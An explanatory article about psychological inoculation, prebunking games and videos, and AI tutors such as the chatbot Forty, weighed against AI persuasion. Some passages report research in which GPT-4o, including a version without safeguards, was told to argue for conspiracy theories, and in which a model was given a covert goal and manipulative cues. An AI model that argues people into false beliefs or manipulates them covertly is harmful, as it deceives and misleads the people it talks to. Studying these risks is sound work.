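# Can AI tutors protect people from manipulation better than AI can manipulate them?

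## What inoculation, persuasion and manipulation mean

Psychological inoculation builds resistance to persuasion by showing people a weakened form of a misleading argument together with its refutation, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full-strength version. Psychologists have worked on the idea since the early 1960s, mostly using essays, videos and games. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text and can hold a conversation, can now inoculate people too, but it can also supply the misleading argument.

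Two recent experiments used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, both to counter misinformation and to promote it. For *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot named Forty that gives people practice in resisting misleading claims, most of them about health. In a lesson on dental hygiene, Forty first appears to agree with a misconception, then pushes the user to find the facts that refute it. Afterwards the user reads a polished five-paragraph essay that misuses citations to attack the true belief. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. They then instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against the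 theory.

Forty is an AI tutor, an LLM that teaches through dialogue. It teaches people to recognise and resist misleading persuasion. It starts much as a manipulator would, by arguing for something false, but the user then takes the argument apart, and this second step makes it a tutor. Costello and colleagues' chatbot had no such step in either role. They ran both the standard GPT-4o and a version without safeguards, the training and rules that make a model refuse or resist harmful instructions.

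Researchers sort protective measures partly by timing. Prebunking means inoculating or warning people before they encounter a false claim or a misleading technique. Debunking means correcting a false claim that they have already encountered or believe. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that "prebunking" is a looser term than "inoculation", since people also apply it to warnings and labels that do not meet the criteria for inoculation. The same lesson about vaccines can prebunk a rumour for a reader who has never heard it and debunk it for one who half believes it.

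### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) also treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Other writers use the words differently, so a headline about "AI persuasion" may or may not cover lying. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), for example, keeps "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate.

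The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is also contentious in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks. A single conversation can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames a client about their body.

Many definitions of manipulation depend on concealment. The safety report describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert. But *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also lists guilt trips and threats to sulk, which the target can usually see. The entry acknowledges that not everyone will count every tactic on its list as manipulation.

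Whether influence bypasses reason is no clearer a test of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which give the viewer no new information but do not clearly seem manipulative. The test also misses manipulation that relies on people's reasoning, as when a candidate quotes scripture only so that religious voters will infer he is one of them. A speaker can also mislead by selecting and arranging true statements, which is known as paltering. True statements can mislead even when nobody intends them to. The *Chicago Tribune* once ran an accurate headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline implied that the vaccine had caused the death, though there was no evidence of this at the time. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*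 (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why its definition of misinformation includes misleading claims as well as false ones.

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential philosophical account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper argues that this account fails. It is also especially hard to apply to LLMs, because it depends on what the manipulator thinks. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) avoid this problem by counting any change an AI system makes to its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, whether or not anyone intended it.

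According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the EU's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the ban on manipulative systems also applies without human intent to deceive, but only if significant harm is reasonably likely. The summary says that "lawful persuasion" may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must include an explanation of the AI system's objectives and how it works.

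Whether a model's behavior in an experiment counts as manipulation depends on the test used. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a model a covert goal in two versions of the same task. In one version, they told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they did not, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Both versions count as manipulation under a test based on disclosure, since the participant did not know the goal in either, but the second might be acceptable under a test based on honest reasons.

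Most measurements cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because a belief rating changes in the same way whether a good argument or a trick changed it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" and count the model's manipulative cues separately. They regard manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, and a bad result for the target as a further harm. Honest persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical risk report, does not separate the two and treats a significant shift of opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". Such figures measure how far an AI system can shift people's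 opinions, but not whether it does so fairly.

### Teaching, correcting and alerting

An AI system can protect someone in three ways, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

An AI tutor can teach a skill that the person must later use alone. A fair test of that skill uses new material and no chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested people this way. Over a month, participants repeatedly judged a mix of real and fabricated news items, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without help. If the study had stopped at the discussion, it could not have shown whether participants had become better at judging news or were only relying on the chatbot.

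An AI tutor can correct a particular belief, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to argue against a conspiracy theory. The person doesn't need to learn any general skill. Correction is a form of persuasion, and a chatbot uses much the same abilities to talk someone out of a false belief as to talk them into it.

An AI tutor can also alert someone during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in LLMs. An alert doesn't rely on the person's memory, but it helps only where the tool is running, and the person still has to notice and act on it.

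Real systems do not always fit into one of these categories. Forty resembles pure teaching in that the user does the refuting, but each lesson covers four misconceptions and the hostile essay that follows attacks on those same four points. The essay therefore tests whether people can defend points they have just practised. It does not test whether they would cope any better with a claim Forty never raised, which the broader promise of an AI tutor depends on.

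### How to read a persuasion experiment

The usual experiment is simple. A participant rates a statement from 0 (certainly false, or total disagreement) to 100, talks with a chatbot, and rates it again. Chance decides who gets which conversation. This random assignment matters because it spreads every other difference between people, including those nobody thought to measure, about evenly across the groups. A control group goes through the same ratings without the persuasive conversation, to show how far answers drift anyway. The persuasive effect is what remains:

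persuasive effect = (change in the chatbot group) − (change in the control group)

If one group moves from 50 to 62 while its control group moves from 50 to 52, the effect is 10 points. This is an average, so everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot.

The meaning of an effect size depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues' control participants flipped over information cards that also favored one side, so the study compared a conversation with slanted reading rather than with no information. Costello and colleagues had no control group, because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Random assignment still supports their comparison between arguing for and arguing against, but estimating the effect of either one alone relies on those earlier experiments.

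Some researchers report effects in standard deviations instead of points. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it allows comparison between scales of different lengths, but the result depends on how much the participants' ratings vary. A 10-point effect equals 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and a full standard deviation if it is 10. Costello and colleagues report both units. They recruited people who were unsure of a theory, and such people's ratings start closer together than the general public's would, so the same number of points equals more standard deviations.

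Inoculation is meant to keep a belief from weakening, so an experiment has to challenge the belief after the lesson and measure how well it holds. Szabó and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about a true claim before the lesson, after the lesson, and again after reading a hostile essay. The drop between the last two ratings measures the essay's effect. Each participant covered four topics, one with Forty, one by reading a supportive text, one by writing refutations, and one with no treatment. The researchers rotated the order of the four methods so that tiredness would not always affect the same one. The drop on the untreated topic shows how easily that person is swayed without any preparation.

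They treated their 15-step scale as a ranking, in which the distance from 7 to 8 need not equal the distance from 14 to 15. Converting a result to a 100-point scale would therefore not make it comparable with Costello and colleagues' points. The safety report gives a similar warning about its table of persuasion studies, because researchers measured effects in different ways.

All these ratings are self-reports, often from paid participants. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to commit in principle to an action and then to commit money, which is closer to what a manipulator would want.

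### What "better" has to cover

The question of whether AI protects people from manipulation better than it manipulates them has at least six parts, and the answer could differ from one part to another.

Effect per conversation is the easiest part to measure in experiments. A persuader succeeds by changing a belief, while a tutor succeeds by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Comparing the two on one scale requires exposing people with and without the tutor's protection to the same attack. The result is the protection share, the fraction of the attack's effect that the protection removes. A tutor's score for teaching people to spot manipulation techniques is not a substitute for this measure.

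The effect of a lesson has to last until the attack comes, and the attacker may choose when that is. In Szabó and colleagues' experiment, the essay came immediately after the lesson, which is practical for online crowd work but not very realistic.

Protection should also be selective. Discernment is the ability to tell reliable from unreliable content, and it differs from response bias, a general tendency to call content false (or true) whatever its quality. If a reader believes 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, a lesson that cuts the second figure to 30% without changing the first improves discernment. A lesson that lowers the figures to 60% and 30% leaves the gap unchanged, and the reader simply believes less of everything. A test made up only of false headlines would score the two lessons the same. Van der Linden and colleagues also note that a test with more false items than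 true ones can itself produce scepticism. Forty's test has a related limitation, because participants read only one essay and it is misleading, so someone who had merely become stubborn would do well.

For both protection and manipulation, the cost includes reaching people as well as running a model. The safety report observes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and Simon similarly thinks that attention is harder to win than an argument.

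Reach is the share of an intended audience that receives a message or takes part in a conversation. Prebunking lessons are at a disadvantage here because people must opt in, as van der Linden and colleagues say. Nudges, such as a prompt on a social media site to think about accuracy, work without anyone signing up. If a lesson removed half of an attack's effect but only one person in ten took it, the average effect across the audience would fall by about 5%, assuming that those who took it were as easy to sway as the rest. The University of Oulu reports that Forty went onto a public website, and Szabó argues there that AI can deliver such conversations "at population scale", but that is a claim about capacity, and reach still depends on how many people choose to take part.

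Finally, access concerns who can use these systems. Burtell and Woodside expect money, personal data, AI expertise and regulation to decide who gains persuasive power from AI. Protection has barriers too. According to van der Linden and colleagues, researchers have done too little to adapt and test prebunking across cultures, especially outside North America and Western Europe. Szabó and colleagues' participants all spoke English as a first language and used desktop computers.

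## How inoculation works and how well it protects

The idea of inoculating people against arguments comes from William McGuire, an American social psychologist who ran his main experiments on it in the early 1960s. McGuire chose beliefs that nearly everyone held and hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. He suspected that these beliefs were fragile because people had never needed to defend them and so had no answers ready for an attack, much as a body never exposed to a germ has no antibodies against it.

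Participants were first given a defence of the belief and later read an essay attacking it. One kind of defence only gave reasons for the belief, while the other raised a few objections and refuted them. Refutation protected the belief better, even though it meant telling people things that counted against what they believed. It also gave some protection against objections that the defence had never mentioned, so people had apparently gained more than answers to particular objections. Szabó and colleagues' test of the chatbot Forty follows McGuire's design closely.

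### Threat and refutation

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes inoculation as having two parts. First, a forewarning makes people feel that someone is about to attack their attitudes. Then they see a weakened dose of the misleading material along with its refutation. In the classical account, the feeling of threat motivates people to resist, and the refutation equips them to do so.

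Studies have produced conflicting results on the role of threat in inoculation. Amazeen, Krishna and Su (2026), in *Apprehensive or Motivational Threat*, studied 1,150 US adults who encountered disinformation about COVID-19 and genetically modified organisms. Apprehension was crucial to resistance, but "motivational threat", roughly a readiness to defend oneself, had no influence. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* tested a five-day game and found no role for perceived threat. Players got better at recognising misinformation because they knew more about persuasive tactics. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that what people remembered of an inoculation predicted how long its effect lasted, and that motivation played a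 minor part.

The last two results suggest that inoculation works largely like ordinary teaching and protects people for as long as they remember the lesson. Amazeen and colleagues' finding about apprehension doesn't fully fit that account, so the medical metaphor may still describe something that "teaching" leaves out.

### From single claims to techniques

In passive inoculation, people read or watch someone else's refutation, while in active inoculation they help to produce it. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* that the medium doesn't determine which kind it is. A game can be passive if the player clicks a lot but refutes nothing, and a written exercise can be active. Forty, discussed in the next section, is active in this sense.

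Inoculation can also target a single claim or a technique. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change prepares readers for the claim that scientists disagree. A message about emotionally manipulative language prepares them for any claim that uses it. The second approach scales better because its designers don't need to know which falsehood is coming or decide contested facts. But a technique is only a clue to falsehood, since true reports can be frightening and people can state falsehoods calmly. Much of the dispute over whether inoculation works is about this difference between recognizing a technique and recognizing a falsehood.

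The best-known technique-based inoculation is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player becomes a fake news creator who has to attract followers without losing all credibility. Players learn six techniques and earn a badge for each: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. More than a million people have played the game, which is available in over 20 languages. A sister game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, covers three techniques in about five minutes.

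Early results looked strong. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned people to play *Bad News* or an unrelated game and had them rate the reliability of misleading posts before and after. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). Later results were more mixed. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, used two sets of false news items. Some players rated the first set before the game and the second set after it, while others rated them in the reverse order. *Bad News* lowered the perceived reliability of one set (d = 0.20) but not of the other (d = 0.03). With so few items in each test, the choice of items can decide the result.

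### The prebunking videos and their field tests

A 15-minute game suits people who are already interested. To reach everyone else, Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds, each on a different manipulation technique. Each video warns of an attack, explains what is wrong with the technique and then gives a harmless, funny example. The video on incoherent arguments uses a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

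In five laboratory-style experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version with similar content, and participants saw one of the two at random. The results below show how much each video widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, in standard deviations of each rating.

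| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

All five videos taught people to recognise the technique, but only four improved their judgements of trustworthiness, and only three improved what they said they would share. So people can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without becoming less willing to share content that uses it.

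Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts in the United States. About 5.4 million people saw the adverts, and 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one optional question about which technique, if any, appeared in a sentence, such as one claiming that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or does nothing. In all, 11,432 viewers answered, as did 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video.

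The viewers did slightly better. Roozenbeek and colleagues put the average gain at about 5%, while *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as 5% to 10%. The lower figure describes the average better, because the result was h = 0.09, where h measures the gap between two proportions, and that can't amount to more than about 4.5 percentage points. Only one of the six test sentences showed a gain of around 10 points (h = 0.21). The overall result also fell just short of h = 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

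Even that modest gain may partly reflect who took the test. The viewers had all watched 30 seconds of an advert they could have skipped, while most people shown the advert did not watch that long. The comparison group was not selected this way, and people patient enough to watch an advert about manipulation may already be better at spotting it.

The later study, by van der Linden and colleagues, used Instagram, where people scroll quickly and pay less attention. In February 2025, a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation, which used the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. About 12% of them watched at least half of it, and the researchers then polled users from this group. Of the 403 who answered, 59.6% correctly identified the technique in a new headline, compared with 38.2% of 403 users who had not seen the advert.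 Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, though the respondents were probably different people from the same two groups.

A gap of 21 points is several times what the YouTube test found, but the poll was a much weaker test. It had one question with two possible answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the comparison group's 38% means something about the question drew people towards the wrong answer. The advert may have taught viewers to spot manipulation, or just which of two unfamiliar labels went with a scary headline. Fewer than 1% of users answered. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers separated the groups by birth month. This is a sensible substitute, but it couldn't correct for only one group having to watch half an advert to qualify.

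### Sensitivity and response bias

Every sentence in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique, so the test could not show whether people had become better at recognizing manipulation or had only changed how readily they called any sentence manipulative. Researchers can separate the two using signal detection theory, but only if the test also includes honest items.

The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader some impression of how true it is. True headlines tend to give a stronger impression than false ones, but the two overlap. The reader sets a cut-off and believes everything above it. Believing a true headline is a hit, and believing a false one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, the theory's measure of discernment, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines give:

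d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Response bias depends on where the cut-off lies. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the usual formula:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the reader tends to believe things, and a positive c that the reader tends to doubt them.

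A trusting reader might believe 95% of true headlines and 70% of false ones, and two different lessons could each cut belief in the false ones to 39%.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| After lesson A | 80% | 39% | 41 points | 1.12 | −0.28 |
| After lesson B | 95% | 39% | 56 points | 1.92 | −0.68 |

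Only lesson B taught the reader anything. Lesson A raised the cut-off for believing a headline and left d′ unchanged, yet the gap between belief in true and false headlines grew from 25 points to 41. A researcher who looked only at that gap would have called lesson A a success. The gap grew because the reader began by believing almost every true headline. Few true headlines were near the cut-off, so raising it mostly made the reader reject false ones.

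The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of true and false headlines have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. When people rate headlines on a scale, researchers can avoid that assumption by using the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

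### Discernment or suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to data the games' developers had already published. They found five papers with usable ratings of both true and false news, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. They concluded that the games mostly made people more inclined to call everything false.

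In Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden's experiment, the AUC of the people who played *Bad News* went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their response bias, on an index from −1 (calling everything true) to +1 (calling everything false), rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another experiment, with 58 players, the AUC stayed at 0.88 while the bias index rose from −0.16 to 0.14.

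The largest dataset, with 13,564 players, did show a statistically clear improvement, from 0.88 to 0.91. The critics discount it because the researchers had invented the three false headlines, while the two true ones had received wide news coverage and players rated them as very reliable before the game. A randomised test of *Go Viral!* also showed a gain, from 0.86 to 0.89, but its control group gained almost as much, from 0.84 to 0.86.

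However, the same results are also consistent with a small real gain alongside a larger rise in suspicion. Seven of the eight groups of players in the reanalysis had a higher AUC afterwards, by between 0.01 and 0.03, and none had a lower one. Several of these groups were too small for a change of that size to stand out from chance.

Independent teams then collected new data. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues had four groups of psychology students each repeat the experiment of Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden with more true posts in the test. All four groups found that the game reduced belief in false posts, as the original had. The game also reduced belief in true posts by the same or nearly the same amount.

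The most favourable earlier result for *Bad News* came from 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. They all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. Discernment didn't improve and response bias didn't change significantly, so the experiment is evidence against the game's benefits but doesn't confirm its harms. It had no control group and only eight headlines in each test, two of them true.

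Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why the game might fail to teach discernment. It trains people to spot false news but teaches them little about recognising true news. Some of its warning signs also appear in good journalism. Reputable newspapers, for example, ran highly polarised coverage of COVID-19. People may also judge headlines mainly by intuition, which explicit rules don't improve. If so, practice with feedback should work better than a list of tricks. Discernment did improve in experiments that added feedback exercises to *Bad News*, but Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible.

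Extra suspicion matters a good deal if most of what people read is true. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 headlines are true and the trusting reader takes lesson A. The reader then believes about 2 false headlines instead of 3.5, but rejects about 19 true ones instead of 5. People also seem to be too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 results from 67 papers and found that in 203 of those results, people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news. Blanket suspicion does little harm to someone facing a persuader who lies most of the time, because there are few true claims to reject.

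Defenders of inoculation responded with the same kind of analysis the critics had used. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. The meta-analysis covers much more data than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, which left out the videos.

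The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the result persuasive but not decisive. All 33 experiments come from the same extended group of researchers, so pooling them would not remove a flaw they all share. For example, the test items might have clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging real news. Stafford points out that independent research has found that inoculation makes people more sceptical but no better at telling true news from false.

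*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also pooled individual data, from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, but reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discernment and made people more likely to call things false. Paying people was the only method that improved discernment without changing how readily they called things false, which may mean that some errors come more from lack of effort than lack of skill.

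Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as a right answer. In the video experiments, a post counted as manipulative if the researchers had written a manipulation technique into it, and some of these posts made no false claim. Learning to spot a technique will raise scores on such posts, but it may not help people decide whether a headline is true.

In 2024, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in five studies with 7,286 people. It helped people spot the manipulation, but didn't by itself help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether a claim is true. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy prompts alone had no significant effect. Apparently people need both to know what manipulation looks like and to think about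 truth when they judge a headline.

Earlier summaries of the field are less useful than their citation counts suggest. A widely cited meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2023, reported that inoculation improves discernment. Loughnan and colleagues concluded that at least 11 of the studies behind its figure for how credible people found misinformation should not have been included, and that some of its sample sizes were implausible. Their letter concerns errors in one calculation and doesn't show that inoculation fails.

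The same group has since published a systematic review of games and videos, *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026). In a summary for Media Education Lab, *Assessing the Evidence for Digital Interventions to Inoculate against Misinformation* (2025), Loughnan calls these tools promising and empirically supported, but says it is unclear whether they count as effective inoculation. If a game helps for some reason other than a warning followed by a refutation, a chatbot tutor that copies the warning and refutation may leave out whatever made the game work.

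There is good evidence that the videos teach people to recognise manipulation techniques. For *Bad News*, there is stronger evidence that it makes people more suspicious than that it makes them better at telling true news from false, and any improvement in the latter is probably small. The conflict between the two large pooled analyses is unresolved, and the most useful next step would be for outside teams to run tests with many real headlines, both true and false.

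### Decay and boosters

Most of these results come from tests done within minutes or hours of the lesson. Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to test how quickly the effects fade and whether a second dose helps.

The first experiment used an inoculation text about climate science. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Among people with no protection, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who had just read the inoculation text, the estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1% despite the petition. Blocking the petition's effect completely would only have kept the estimate at 84.7%, so the text must have done more than that, probably by also informing people about the consensus. Because every group read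 the petition, these figures don't cleanly measure the share of its effect that the text blocked.

The advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, though a second statistical test only weakly supported the 29-day result. Participants who read the same text again on day eight had an advantage of 0.48 on day 29, but the difference between reading it once and reading it twice was not statistically significant.

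The effect of *Bad News* faded faster. In an experiment with 674 people, players rated misleading posts as much less reliable right after playing (0.78 standard deviations). After nine days the effect had shrunk to 0.24 and was no longer significant. After 29 days Maertens and colleagues found no significant effect, even among people who had played a booster version of the game in between, though the data were too weak to rule one out. The ratings covered only misleading posts, so the effect could have been general suspicion as much as skill at spotting manipulation.

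Protection lasted longer in the video experiments, where, as with the text, it could remain for a month. The five-month result on Instagram goes well beyond that, and van der Linden and colleagues offer two explanations. An advert about a single technique is easier to remember than a game about six. The more motivated viewers may also have been the ones who answered the later poll, in which case the advert's effect may have faded in everyone else. But Sun and colleagues report that better discernment became evident only after three to four weeks and came with a stricter cut-off.

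Strengthening memory seems to be the most promising way to slow the decay. In the climate experiment, people who reread the text recalled it better three weeks later than people who read it once, by 0.74 standard deviations, but they were no more motivated to defend themselves. Maertens and colleagues therefore recommend boosters that help people remember the refutation. Warning people again that someone may mislead them is unlikely to be enough.

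## Chatbots that teach people to resist false claims

Unlike a text or video, which gives everyone the same refutation, a chatbot can ask what someone already thinks, let them work out the refutation themselves and press them if their answer is weak. Only a few experiments have tested whether this makes people harder to mislead. The two most informative are Szabó and colleagues' test of a chatbot called Forty on the website MindFort, and a much larger trial of a chatbot that prebunked rumours about the 2024 US election.

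### How Forty teaches

On each MindFort topic, participants rate their certainty about the true claim, take the lesson (which they skip on one topic), rate their certainty again, read the hostile essay, and then give a third rating and answer questions about motivation.

In the reading lesson, participants had to spend at least three minutes on a five-paragraph essay that gave facts supporting the true claim but didn't mention the misconceptions. The writing lesson listed four misconceptions and asked participants to refute them, using outside sources but not AI.

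In the chatbot lesson, when a participant objects to a misconception, Forty asks for reasons and evidence. One participant questioned the idea that daily brushing damages tooth enamel, asking whether the damage depended on the brush and on how long and hard people brushed. Forty asked how they could find out. The participant didn't want to do research but argued well from common sense, and Forty stopped asking for sources. When another participant wanted scientific information, Forty gave them the name of a database and some search terms. When a third asked for sources, Forty refused and explained that searching for them would be better practice.

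Forty both attacks the user's belief and helps defend it, and these roles conflict. Szabó and colleagues noticed that its helpfulness made its false claims less threatening, and one participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". They suggest giving each role to a separate chatbot. The method also depends on the user's effort, since a participant who answered only "ok" gave Forty nothing to build on.

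### What the MindFort results show

Szabó and colleagues recruited 65 people and analysed results from 61, excluding four who failed an attention check. The table shows the average change in certainty about the true claim, on the 15-point scale.

| Lesson | During the lesson | After the essay | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
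| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |

Forty had by far the best averages after the essay, but the statistical tests support a much weaker claim than those made publicly. The University of Oulu announced that Forty had outperformed reading and writing, and Szabó and colleagues answer "Yes" on their project page to whether arguing with a chatbot can make people immune to fake news.

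Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly in how much certainty participants lost after the essay (p = 0.09). The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if all four conditions had the same effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In direct comparisons, Forty did significantly better than no lesson (p = 0.001), but not significantly better than reading (p = 0.07) or writing (p = 0.08).

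Szabó and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for some people and topics being easier to sway than others. In this model, none of the lessons differed significantly from no lesson. Its estimates imply that people lost 1.72 points with no lesson, 1.68 after writing, 1.40 after talking to Forty and 1.27 after reading.

The claim that Forty beat reading and writing comes from a further analysis, in which Szabó and colleagues adjusted each person's results for how much certainty they had lost on the topic with no lesson. The overall test still found no difference (p = 0.64), but in direct comparisons Forty now did better than reading (p = 0.004) and writing (p = 0.033). This is odd, because the adjustment applies the same number to a person's results with Forty and with reading, so it can't change the gap between them. The p-values probably changed for another reason, such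 as which outliers the researchers removed.

Outliers may also explain why the averages in the table don't add up. The change during the lesson plus the change after the essay should equal the change from start to finish. For Forty, the two changes add up to −0.26, but the reported figure is −1.35. For reading, they add up to −1.51, but the reported figure is −0.54. Szabó and colleagues dropped scores that lay far outside the middle half of the data. If they did this separately for each measure, each column describes a slightly different set of people.

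That could make Forty look better than it was. If most people's certainty hardly moved after the essay, the middle half of the scores spans a narrow range, and anyone whose certainty fell sharply, the very people Forty failed to protect, counts as an outlier. The scores after the essay were about half as spread out for Forty as for the other conditions, which fits this explanation, but real protection would also produce a narrow spread.

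Between the start and end of the experiment, people lost the least certainty when they had only read the supporting essay. The conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.01), but no two differed significantly from each other after correction for multiple comparisons. This result is surprising because McGuire had found that supporting arguments protect beliefs less well than refutations do. The experiment was probably too small to rank the lessons, since it had 61 participants and the essay swayed them much more easily on some of the four topics than on others.

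The essay also followed the lesson immediately. Szabó and colleagues say that inoculation usually works better after a delay, because people have time to absorb what they learned, but the studies of decay in the previous section suggest that protection weakens over time. The experiment measured protection only over a few minutes. Over that period, Forty may protect people better than no lesson, but there is no good evidence that it works better than a page of facts.

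### Prebunking election rumours

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They assigned about 90% of participants to a chatbot and the rest to a written article. GPT-4o wrote the text for both. Half the participants received prebunking about either voter fraud or errors in the voter rolls. The other half, a placebo group, received a conversation or article about making a plan to vote and about voting bans for people with felony convictions.

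Everyone then read two real articles that repeated the rumours. The voter fraud rumour was that non-citizens could have swung results in Arizona and Nevada, and the voter roll rumour was that the rolls contained dead people and voters supposedly over 150 years old. Participants rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10 before the prebunking and after reading the articles.

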